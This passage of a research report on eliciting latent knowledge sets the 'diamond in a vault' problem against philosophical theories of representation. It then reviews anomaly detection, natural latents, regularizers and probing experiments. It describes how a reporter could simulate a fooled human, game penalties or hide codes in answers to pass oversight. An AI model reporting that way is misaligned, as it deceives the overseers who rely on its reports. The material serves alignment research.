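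Philosophers of mind face the same two difficulties with brain states. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog. The dog causes it, but so do the reflected light and the image on the retina, and in poor light a horse might cause it too. Jerry Fodor called the second difficulty the disjunction problem, because the state might seem to mean "dog, or horse in poor light". This problem defeats the view that a symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it, which *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, presents as the crude causal theory. The theory can't explain how a thought could be mistaken, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. If crumpled paper makes someone think "cat", the theory implies that the thought is partly about crumpled paper.

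Landau and Keren argue against the claim that large AI models are converging on one true picture of reality. Similar patterns of activity in two models don't determine what the patterns represent, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about mapping a model's states to facts in the world. Landau and Keren also cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations, so a large predictor could contain many variables that happen to match D in the training cases.

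Philosophers answer these problems with theories of what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another. If one of these theories worked for the predictor, the owner could apply it to each candidate variable.

### Several routes to one source

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, holds that a signal is about the condition at its source on which the signal lawfully depends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version, in which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. To indicate something, a state must guarantee it, given the background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as only visitors ring doorbells. It would no longer indicate a visitor if squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts. The state gets its function from the period when evolution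 or learning recruited it, so later failures to indicate count as errors.

Dretske tested this on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them down towards sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive, but someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upward, which kills them. The bacteria seem to make a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but the function could equally be to indicate magnetic north, in which case the magnets worked perfectly. Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearby causes would cover everything its inner state responds to. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies, because it can't learn any more.

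Suppose one variable in the predictor depends on the camera, a pressure plate and a thermal probe, and after retraining also on a newly installed scale. The variable is then plausibly about the stone and not about light. If it equalled 1 in the doctored room, that would be an error on Dretske's account, which is the verdict the owner wants. To apply the account, the owner has to know what the variable indicated during training and how it would respond to sensors that nobody has installed yet. A predictor that has finished training is in the same position as Loewer's dead creature.

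Requiring several routes also does less to exclude H than one might hope. A viewer who gets the readings from the plate, the probe and the scale takes them into account, so H gains new routes as fast as D does. The guarantee is also strict, so if even one training scene contains glare that looks like a cut stone, a variable that equals 1 there indicates "diamond or glare" rather than the diamond in every scene.

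### Which link depends on which

Fodor wanted a theory of meaning that doesn't depend on history. In his account, called asymmetric dependence, a symbol means "diamond" if diamonds cause it and everything else that causes it does so only because diamonds do. A film of a diamond makes people say "diamond" because real diamonds do. If people stopped using the word for diamonds, they would stop using it for the film, but if they learned to tell the film from a real diamond, they would still use the word for diamonds. The viewer in the doctored room therefore means "diamond" rather than "diamond or film", and is mistaken.

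The pattern of light that diamonds reflect is harder to exclude as the meaning of "diamond". If that light stopped prompting the word, diamonds would stop prompting it too, at least by sight, but if all diamonds turned black, the light would still prompt it. This one-way dependence seems to favour the light, the nearer cause, over the diamond. Fodor replied, much as Dretske did, that diamonds can prompt the word through indefinitely many patterns of light, touch and testimony, no single one of which is necessary.

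For the predictor, this test would at least rule out H. The diamond affects H only through the footage, and footage of a glittering stone affects H whether or not a diamond produced it. But the test is hard to run. Fodor's condition concerns how the variable would respond if the link between diamonds and their appearance were different, but cutting a connection inside the network shows only which activations influence which others. A tester might therefore have to train another predictor on a world of black diamonds. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, criticises both Fodor's appeal to present-day dependencies and Dretske's appeal to history, arguing among other things that Dretske's account of learning doesn't secure the possibility of error he needed.

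### What the variable is for

Ruth Millikan works out what a state means by looking at the system that uses it, which she calls its consumer. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and the consumer of its visual state is its system for catching prey. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means that there is food there. It doesn't mean that a fly is reflecting light, because the light didn't feed the frogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes a worry about ruling out the light this way, since frogs can't catch flies without it.

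For the vault's predictor, the account could give a much less welcome result. Training rewards accurate video, so the picture plays the part that food plays for the frog. The consumer of the predictor's internal states is the component that outputs the forecast, and it succeeds when its pixels are correct. A reporter trained on labels is in a similar position. Its answers succeed when they match the labeller's verdict, and the diamond matters only insofar as it affects that verdict. A reporter that answers "yes" in the doctored room may therefore have done exactly what it was trained to do.

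Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with the example of the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

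On Karen Neander's theory, the kimu's visual state represents red, because its visual system responds to red and has no sensitivity to snorf. To choose between near and distant causes, she considers which response is the means to the other. Evolution selected the visual system for responding to light as a means of responding to objects, not the reverse, so its states represent objects. Applied to the predictor, this rule favours a stone over the light from it, but the state represents only those features of the stone that the predictor can detect. Similarly, Neander holds that a frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, since the frog can't see nutritional value. If nothing in the predictor's input distinguished diamond from a perfect fake, its state would represent a glittering cut stone, and a value of 1 for the fake would be correct.

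The owner also wants to know where the diamond will be after the vault has carried out a plan, but the diamond's future location can't have caused the predictor's present state. Neander limits her theory to perception, so it would have to be extended to cover forecasts. Dretske's version handles them better, because he allows a state to indicate something when both have a common cause, such as the diamond's current position.

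*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies such theories to language models and argues that training history determines what counts as success. Suppose Poland quietly moves its capital to Kraków and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict the next word still succeeds with "Warsaw", while a model also trained to answer truthfully now fails with it. But even the first model might use real geography to predict words. Similarly, a predictor trained on pixels might forecast them by working out where the diamond is, so knowing its task doesn't settle which variables it uses.

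Williams proposes to test this by shifting a model's activations closer either to the real structure or to the statistics of the words, and seeing which shift improves its performance more. This comparison is possible because the real structure and the word statistics sometimes differ. For example, writers probably pair Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Williams discusses, moving activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models worse at naming its country. Williams points out that the experiment didn't test the rival explanation from word statistics, and that it scored pretrained models on whether their answers were true, although their task was to produce probable text. In the vault, D and H differ only under undetectable tampering, and researchers would have to know both values in those cases to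 know which way to shift the activations.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, bases a component's function on the purposes of designers and users rather than on training history. They needn't know how the parts work. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fracture, and on this view the minerals had that function even though no Roman knew about them. The owner uses the reporter to find out where the diamond is, so a component that helps by carrying information about the diamond represents the diamond. This correctly counts "yes" in the doctored room as an error. But H also carries information about the diamond on ordinary nights, so it could qualify as a representation of the diamond that happens to be wrong tonight, and the owner would still have to find the accurate one.

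### The stuff in the samples

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that a word for a natural kind applies to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples people used to introduce the word. For "diamond", the samples are stones in rings and shop windows, and their nature is a crystal structure of carbon. Glass, light, sensor charge and screens don't have that nature, so D = 0 for the fake, the photograph and the doctored feed. Of these accounts, this one gives the most clearly correct results.

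This approach has a weakness because pointing is ambiguous. Someone who points at a ring is also pointing at a gemstone, a lump of carbon and a source of glitter. Philosophers call this the qua ("as") problem, because the speaker must mean the object *as* a mineral, say, and not as an ornament. People resolve the ambiguity with other words or with an understanding of what kind of thing they mean. An owner who picks out "whatever these training cases have in common" is pointing at the diamond, the light, the image and the viewer's conclusion at once. To specify the mineral, the owner needs to know which of the predictor's variables concern minerals.

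Christiano and colleagues apply a similar idea to an AI that has to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry, so they suggest asking why the object is the way it is, and then asking the same about each cause. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. They make a similar point about a chair that somebody replaces with a lookalike at 7:05. People can argue about what counts as the same chair, but it is plainly wrong to explain the chair's appearance at 7:06 by saying that nothing has happened to it.

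They also consider people who believe that miasma causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill from a virus after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the virus caused the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say there was no miasma. They would not accept miasma as a serious counterexample, because the concept is too vague. On this approach, a doctored image of a diamond doesn't count as a diamond, because the appearance doesn't have its usual cause. Telling the causes apart requires access to the predictor's account of how the image came about.

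*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) argues that a language model's words refer both because the model belongs to a chain of speakers, which is how names refer, and because its internal model of the world matches the world. If belonging to the chain is enough, a reporter's "diamond" refers to diamonds even if the reporter computes H. "The diamond is there" is then a false statement about the diamond in the doctored room rather than a true one about the viewer. This clarifies what the reporter's sentence means, but the owner still doesn't know where in the predictor to find D.

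### When a model knows a fact

Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge, but they list features that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. For a reporter that answers "yes" when the diamond is gone, they come to this:

1. The question is unambiguously about something in the world, here the diamond, both in this case and in the relevant training cases.
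2. The two answers are very different.
3. The diamond has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
4. The model understands how people talk about diamonds, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where people can tell, if that lowered its loss.
5. The diamond matters to the model's main task, because the best forecast depends on where it is.
6. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the diamond, and this correlation is responsible for lowering the loss.
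7. In this particular case, and because of that feature, the forecast has a lower loss in the real world than it would have if the diamond had been there.

The sixth feature comes closest to the accounts based on function, and it gives a reason to treat D and H differently. If the predictor uses H to forecast what people in the video will do, then H lowers the loss because it correlates with their behaviour, and that correlation would remain useful even if they were wrong about the diamond.

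The seventh depends on which alternative we imagine. If the diamond had been there and the feed had still been doctored, the video would have been the same, and so would the loss. If nobody had tampered with the feed or the diamond, the shadows in tonight's video might have been slightly different, and the forecast of a doctored feed would have done worse. Christiano and colleagues don't settle which comparison to use. A predictor might even forecast a looped recording perfectly without working out whether anyone later took the diamond, and it would be hard to insist that such a predictor knew. They accept that, for now, people have to judge what counts as knowledge, but they think the methods proposed so far fail in cases where there is little to dispute.

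### Reading the predictor early

A training method can use the fact that causes come before their effects without needing a theory of meaning. If the predictor works through events roughly in the order they happen, it computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the final video. Christiano and colleagues consider letting the reporter select which of the predictor's activations to read, then penalising it for all the computation needed to produce them. This resembles attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the earliest one that works. They also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work.

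Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen later rips. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator has to wait until it is clear whether the viewer will notice anything, so its penalty is larger.

The counterexample is a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond and then steals the diamond only if nobody will find out. For example, the robber might rig the camera at ten o'clock and reach the pedestal at two.

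| Predictor has worked through events up to | Is the diamond's fate settled? | Is the viewer's conclusion settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine o'clock | No | No |
| Ten o'clock | No | Yes, the viewer will think it is safe |
| Two o'clock | Yes, it is gone | Yes, the viewer will think it is safe |

At ten o'clock, the viewer's conclusion is already settled while the diamond's fate is still open. A reporter can therefore answer "yes" as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be there or the viewer will believe it is. In the training cases both are true or both are false, so this shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy. If it ever saves computation in those cases, the penalty favours it over working out whether the diamond will be there. The saving can be large when each further node of a huge predictor takes a lot of computation.

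The shortcut is another version of "diamond or convincing screen". The earlier version passed because a screen causes the picture, and this one passes because H can be easier to determine than D. A viewer's conclusion always comes after the footage in the vault, but a predictor can work out what it will be much sooner.

### The normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking how the predictor arrives at a picture of a safe diamond. The training set contains scenes in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe. An explanation, π, of the predictor's output on these scenes must account for a very specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, different cameras show consistent views, and the diamond looks the same from minute to minute. For a predictor that simulates physics, π might be that the cameras receive light from a stable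 arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also produces a picture of a safe diamond, the proposal is to check whether π still explains it.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of the video, the picture stays the same but π no longer applies, because the arrangement of atoms changed. π would not apply even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but here a large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement. In their original report, Christiano and colleagues made the related observation that a false picture could have shown almost anything, so if it shows a normal scene, someone worked to make it look normal.

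This method has the considerable advantage that nobody needs to identify D in advance. But it requires a definition of "explanation" and a way to find explanations in a large network, and the Alignment Research Center had neither when it proposed the method. The Center wanted explanations in terms of the network's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, not the training process. After training, the weights determine what the network does with those inputs, so two identical networks with different histories would get the same explanation. Millikan and Dretske, by contrast, hold that history determines what a state represents.

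An explanation can also have several parts. Suppose that, among training scenes where the diamond looks safe, nobody tried to steal it in 90%, the vault stopped a thief in 9.9%, and tampering went unnoticed in 0.1%. The owner doesn't know which reason is bad, but believes that bad reasons account for at most 0.2% of the scenes. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.8% might therefore be the complete set of good ones. Two sets qualify, one with all three reasons and one without tampering. If the diamond looks safe in a new scene because of tampering, the second set can't explain it, so the method flags the scene.

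The same rule can raise false alarms. If the vault had stopped thieves in only 0.1% of the training scenes, the owner could leave out that reason too, and the method would flag a clever new defence as readily as a doctored camera. The Alignment Research Center sees no way to fix this with only one sensor, because the "normal reason" for the reading could be any point on the path that leads to it.

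Its suggested solution is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the stone, and look for the common cause of the two readings. Whether nobody came or the vault stopped a thief, both readings are good because the diamond is safe. If a robber tampers with both sensors, the readings agree for a reason that contributed almost nothing to their agreement in training. The method would therefore accept the new defence and flag the tampering. It also properly rules out H, since the viewer's conclusion causes neither reading.

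Two sensors still don't single out a diamond. The nearest common cause of a good picture and a good weight reading is an object on the plate that looks right and weighs the right amount. A lead glass copy cut to the same weight would do both. A thermal probe would rule out that copy, but a moissanite one could still pass. Each new sensor narrows the common cause, but the owner has to choose sensors that distinguish diamonds from whatever a thief might substitute.

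The Alignment Research Center also suggests smaller problems that don't involve people. One uses a Game of Life grid of 100 by 100 cells with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). In training, whenever the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. The task is to recognise new cases in which two separate gliders happen to arrive with the same timing. The centre expects such problems to be easier than ELK because there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn in them. Johnston and colleagues had mixed results with a related form of anomaly detection on real networks.

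### Variables that two models must share

Christiano and colleagues had no firm reason to expect that functions for translating a predictor's variables into human ones exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which they must. Two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains them with hidden variables of their own, called latents, which may be completely different. Alice wants to guarantee that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Both latents must satisfy the first of these conditions, and Alice gets her guarantee exactly when hers also satisfies the second:

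- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be determined from either of two separate portions, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one portion provides no further information about the other. The guarantee holds because Bob's latent must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and redundancy makes Λ part of that shared information. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, so the guarantee requires Λ to be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

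The results also hold approximately. Redundancy then requires only that knowing either observable leave little uncertainty about Λ, measured as entropy in bits. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same for a second batch of 1,000 flips. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the other. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

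Whether H is a natural latent depends on the choice of observables. Suppose there are 10,000 scenes, with the diamond safe in 9,000, openly stolen in 990 and undetectably stolen in 10. First let X₁ and X₂ be the readings of the camera and the pressure plate, each simply "there" or "gone". Then let them be the contents of the left and right halves of the pedestal, each "diamond" or "empty". The errors, in bits, are:

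| Observables | Condition | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and pressure plate | Mediation | 0.008 | 0 |
| Camera and pressure plate | Redundancy | 0.011 | 0 |
| Two halves of the pedestal | Mediation | 0 | 0.011 |
| Two halves of the pedestal | Redundancy | 0 | 0.008 |

Over the sensor readings, H is a perfect natural latent and D is only an approximate one. This is unavoidable because redundancy requires a variable that can be determined from the camera reading alone. Such a variable can't change while the camera reading stays the same, but D can. Over the contents of the pedestal, D is the perfect natural latent and H is only approximate.

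All the errors in the table are well below those in the coin example, so a tester who allowed for approximation would accept both variables either way. The theorem would then imply, correctly, that each variable nearly determines the other. The two differ in only 10 of 10,000 scenes, too few to change an average much, but a planner searching for good-looking video could easily choose one of them.

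The pedestal is the better choice of observables, but the owner can't use it without knowing which of the predictor's variables describe its two halves. The person's estimate of how likely each half is to be empty must also match the predictor's, and it won't if the person underestimates the chance of undetectable theft. Wentworth and Lorell point out that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

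## Which of the two reporters training is likely to produce

Suppose the owner has applied every clause and condition and two reporters remain, one that answers with D and one that answers with H. Training will still produce one of them, or some mixture. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues about perfect labels doesn't settle which, because it assumes a training method that is indifferent between them. Engineers can give training a preference with a regularizer, a penalty that depends on how the reporter works inside. Training then minimises

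error on the training questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If D and H fit the labels equally well, the smaller penalty decides. Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be larger for the human simulator. They tried penalising size, computing time and the ability to work with many predictors, and found a counterexample to each.

### Size

The direct translator may be smaller than the human simulator, because it needs only a rule for recognising each thing in the predictor's state. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of how diamonds, robbers and cameras affect one another, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator grows as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones, with no obvious limit.

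Suppose that the inhabitants of the Game of Life universe recognise five kinds of object, each a pattern of n by n cells, and that describing how these objects behave takes 2,000 bits. The translator has to store the patterns, which takes 5n² bits at one bit per cell.

| Side of each pattern, in cells | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 20 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
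| 100 | 50,000 bits | 2,000 bits |

A size penalty selects the translator below 20 cells and the simulator above 20. The numbers are invented, but Christiano and colleagues argue for the same pattern of growth. The translator's size grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the simulator's grows more slowly because a larger spaceship still moves in a straight line.

Training a separate reporter for each question helps a little. A reporter that only has to recognise one kind of object stores n² bits, while a simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well. This moves the crossing point to about 45 cells but doesn't remove it.

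It is hard to say whether a real diamond lies above or below the crossing point. In a predictor that represents atoms, a diamond is one small arrangement of carbon repeated many times, so the rule for recognising it could stay short however large the stone is. Christiano and colleagues use a harder example, counting the people in a room when the predictor represents only fundamental fields. They concede that the example isn't very realistic and that physics has only finitely many layers to add. They worry instead about mismatches that nobody can describe as layers.

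Some entrants for the ELK prizes proposed starting below the crossing point and training a series of predictors, each slightly more complex than the last, while penalising only the change from one reporter to the next. The first reporter would be a translator because translation is simple there, and adjusting it should take a smaller change than replacing it with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center replied that a predictor may acquire a second way of predicting with no intermediate steps between it and the first, as with a model of cells and a model of gliders. The new method's influence on the forecast can start very small and grow, but a translator for it has to be added whole, and a simulator may be the smaller addition. The likely result is a hybrid that translates what the predictor still represents in the old way and simulates a person for the rest.

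### Computing time

A penalty on computing time also seems to favour the translator. The simulator has to run human inference over the entire human net to answer even one question, while the translator only has to look something up. With a predictor of 10¹³ nodes, the lookup might be slow too, since almost any question could involve many nodes. But the translator can reuse the results of the difficult inference the predictor has already done, an advantage it doesn't have under a penalty on size.

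Imagine an operator hides the diamond under one of 500 identical cups, and a machine shuffles them for an hour in full view. The operator then looks under the cups, off camera, and labels the scene. To forecast what the camera will show when the machine lifts a cup next week, the predictor must keep track of the diamond. The translator reads the diamond's position from the predictor's state, whereas the simulator has to follow the hour of shuffling again.

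The counterexample is a training set with few questions of this kind. If human inference is easy in every training case, the computation it needs is fixed, and translation becomes slower than simulation once the predictor is large enough. Very hard questions don't necessarily help either. If the plan includes an encrypted message, the simulator can't recover the plain text, but the predictor may not have recovered it, so the translator fails too. The useful questions are of intermediate difficulty, where the predictor has solved a problem that would take the simulator a long time. Even then, repairing the simulator may take less computation than translating everything. In the shuffling scene, a reporter could read the cup's position from the predictor and keep simulating a person for everything else.

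Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample the least discouraging of those they considered, and couldn't rule out that a clever dataset would give translation a large enough advantage. They would also accept a weaker result, in which the best reporter uses a less honest procedure that includes translation as an internal step, which someone might then extract. This hope also applies to the penalty on reading variables that the predictor computes late, where the cheating reporter looks for whichever of D and H is settled first.

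### Working with only one predictor

A translator is useful only with the predictor it was built for. If it determines whether the diamond is there by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, it gives nonsense when attached to another predictor. The human simulator reads only the videos and the plan, so it works with any predictor that represents those the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers.

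The justification is that the translator contains information about the predictor, just as a good dictionary contains information about the language it translates. Suppose describing the predictor takes 1,000,000 bits, but only 900,000 if we already have the translator. The translator takes 50,000 bits and the simulator 2,000, as in the last row of the table.

| | Reporter | Predictor, given the reporter | Total |
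|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 50,000 | 900,000 | 950,000 |
| Human simulator | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 |

The translator now has the lower total although it is 25 times the size of the simulator.

A bad reporter can fake this dependence. It stores a description of the right predictor, spot-checks the predictor against it before answering, and gives nonsense if the check fails. Otherwise it answers as a person would. Such a reporter works with exactly one predictor. With the numbers above, this gains nothing, because storing the description takes the same 1,000,000 bits. But some enormous predictors have very short descriptions. For example, the rules of the Game of Life are short however large the grid is. If the predictor takes 200 bits to describe, the checking reporter takes 2,200 bits in total, while the translator takes at least 50,000.

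Even a predictor with simple laws needs a long description of what the world contains at the start, including people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this saves the proposal, though they say the matter isn't completely settled. The translator and the simulator both contain a full account of how people answer questions, so both shorten the description of the human part of the predictor by about the same amount.

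### Predictors that already contain people

In these comparisons, the simulator includes its own model of human judgement. It could instead reuse the predictor's model, which is likely to be good if the predictor was trained on human writing. If a reference to the right part of the predictor takes 40 bits instead of 2,000, the simulator in the Game of Life example is smaller than the translator even for patterns three cells wide.

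One response is to stop the reporter from reusing this part of the predictor. The reporter could still learn its own model of people, which Christiano and colleagues regard as harder to prevent, though reuse is probably more common in practice.

Reuse can also help the translator. If the predictor has a compact variable for whether the diamond is there, a reference to D may also take 40 bits, and the penalties would then barely favor either reporter. Whether this holds for existing networks is a question for experiments. Before turning to those, this report covers a family of proposals that would change the predictor itself.

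### Making the forecast depend on the answers

In the simplest of these designs, the first half of the model reads the early video and the plan, and answers questions in ordinary human terms. The second half has to forecast the rest of the video from those answers alone. Suppose a robber puts a painted screen in front of the pedestal at ten o'clock and takes the diamond, and the screen rips at noon. If the answers mention the screen and the theft, the second half can forecast an empty pedestal after noon, but if they give what someone watching at eleven would believe, the forecast is wrong. An uninformative reporter therefore makes the model less accurate at its main task.

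The two halves can avoid this by hiding a code in the answers, as in the earlier proposals to make a reporter useful to a second AI. Another objection applies even without a code. The Alignment Research Center considered rewarding answers that would help a person forecast the video, and pointed out that a human simulator gives the most helpful answers. It works from the complete predicted footage and describes a world that behaves as people expect and would produce that footage. If the screen never rips, a person told that "the diamond is safe" will forecast footage of a diamond, which is what the camera shows.

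A more elaborate design includes a frozen simulation of a human reasoner. The predictor works for a while, writes its state into the simulated person's beliefs, lets the person think, then reads the result back and continues. Direct translation makes use of the person's thinking time, whereas writing in only what a viewer would have believed anyway wastes it and makes the forecast worse.

But so do other things. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, a predictor needs the result of some computation C. It makes the simulated person believe that a computer in the corner is running C and that what happens next depends on the output. The person works through C, the predictor uses the result, and the beliefs it gave the person have almost no connection with the vault.

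Varying the moment of the handover at random makes this harder, because the predictor can't determine whether the person will go on thinking or will have to answer a question about the diamond. That defeats a predictor that is honest only when somebody is about to ask. A subtler predictor still passes if it computes what several extra cameras would show if they existed and gives the simulated person those pictures, which are accurate and very useful for forecasting. An imaginary camera behind the pedestal would reveal a photograph taped over the real lens. But if the diamond had been swapped for a perfect fake, the pictures wouldn't reveal it, and the person would report that the diamond is there even though the predictor represents the swap.

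Another version of the idea uses an auxiliary model to compress the predictor's state to the minimum needed to answer a large set of questions, in the hope that the details a simulator needs, such as exact pixels, will be lost. The Alignment Research Center answered that the shortest summary could be built from a human simulator's probabilities, since these leave out everything that means nothing to a person. It wasn't sure such a summary could be computed in practice, and expected real compressors to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

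### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

All the counterexamples so far describe what training could produce. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built networks that contained both a true answer and a mistaken one, to see which a probe would pick up. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded correct answers when the prompt contained the name Alice, and a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high.

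The researchers then trained probes on activations from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions in each set and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates having trustworthy labels only for easy cases and wanting the truth in hard ones where the model's output is wrong. Each score is again the chance that the probe ranks a random true item above a random false one.

| Tested on hard questions | Average score |
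|---|---|
| Probe trained on Bob's own labels, in Bob's contexts | 0.53 |
| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions, in Bob's contexts | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on correct labels, in Alice's contexts | 0.87 |

The best probe thus recovered about 75% of the difference between the first row and the last. Mallen and colleagues reported 89% for questions no harder than those in training.

Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, but some probes on later layers, closer to the output, switched to tracking Bob's errors. Both kinds score well on Alice's questions because the model's upcoming output there is also the right answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer. This rule requires no labels from Bob's contexts, so the owner of a vault could use it.

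Probes trained to reproduce Bob's errors also kept tracking those errors when the name changed to Alice. The models apparently represented both Alice's answer and Bob's whichever name was used, and a probe's training labels determined which answer it tracked.

Contrast-consistent search, which looks for answers that are logically consistent in the way true answers are, recovered 54% of the difference when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions. Because it needs no labels, it is supposed to work when fitted to every question, but then it recovered 15%. Varying the wording of the questions could lower recovery even more. For one model, Mistral 7B, the method's recovery fell from 67% to slightly below zero, while that of the best labelled probe fell from 87% to 83%.

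These results are encouraging about one part of the problem, because they show that a network can hold an accurate, accessible answer while its output is wrong, and that a simple probe trained on easy examples can find it. But the comparison with the vault fails because Alice's labels are correct in every context, so a probe for "what Alice would say" scores exactly as well as a probe for the truth. The owner needs to know what happens when Alice is fooled. Bob's mistakes are also much simpler than a viewer's conclusion, since most follow a one-line rule. And fine-tuning had directly rewarded the models for the correct answers that the probes later recovered.

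### Telling the model who is marking

Harris and colleagues tested their method in two small experiments. In this method, a model is told how reliable each evaluator is and then asked to answer as an ideal evaluator would.

Their first experiment used political writing. They generated 3,240 pairs of prompts on opposed positions, with responses written from four editorial points of view, two progressive and two conservative. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this material in three ways: with the correct label on each example, with no labels, and with shuffled labels. At test time they asked the label-trained models for an unbiased perspective, a label that had not appeared in training. Another language model judged whether each pair of responses was even-handed.

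| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| No labels | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| Before any of this training | 82.0% |

Correct labels reversed a little under half of the loss caused by the slanted material. The original model did best, as expected, because it already had an idea of unbiased writing and hadn't been trained on slanted texts. The improvement shows that labels can help a model associate a bias with its source, but not that a model can work out knowledge an evaluator lacks. The model had already seen neutral writing, and any careful reader could recognise it.

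The second experiment was closer to a reporter. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and half of the answers were wrong. The reward depended on a number s, the evaluator's suggestibility:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage between 33% and 100%. At test time the prompt gave 0%. Over nine runs with different random seeds, the rate of wrongly agreeing with the user fell from 47.9% without labels to 21.6% with them, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The average hides a split. Six runs learned to respond strongly to the label, and three stayed about as agreeable as the original model, whose rate was 47.4%. (These rates appear to be shares of all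 the problems, in which case the original model agreed with nearly every wrong answer.)

The reward table shows why this worked. When s is below 1, contradicting a wrong answer earns more than agreeing with it. s is below 1 in half of the training range, so half of the examples already rewarded the truth, and the model could identify that half from the label. Without the label, agreeing with a wrong answer and contradicting it both earn an average reward of 1, so the model gains nothing by checking the sum. The result might not carry over to the vault, because no evaluator in the training data, however strict the label, rewards "the diamond is gone" when the theft is undetectable.

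Four years earlier the Alignment Research Center had considered the same kind of proposal. Here H(1), H(2) and so on are the verdicts of increasingly careful evaluators. If training mixes their verdicts without labels, it may produce H(M) for some M beyond the best evaluator in the data, and H(M) can still be fooled. Labelling each verdict with its number prevents this, because the model has to reproduce each evaluator's errors separately. But the simplest way to do so is to model where the verdicts came from. If such a model is asked for the verdict of an evaluator who could never have produced any data, it has no basis for an answer, or treats the number as a misprint. Harris and colleagues discuss a similar objection. They think a model will give a hypothetical label some weight, since even a rough description adds information about how its answers will be marked, but they are uncertain.

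### From easy questions to hard ones

Other recent experiments test how far good answers extend beyond the labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a task on which models do better than people. Its method, internal coherence maximization, uses no human labels. It searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The model reached 80% accuracy, as good as it did with correct labels, while five human annotators reached 60%. If the model had merely simulated the annotators, it could not have scored 20 points higher.

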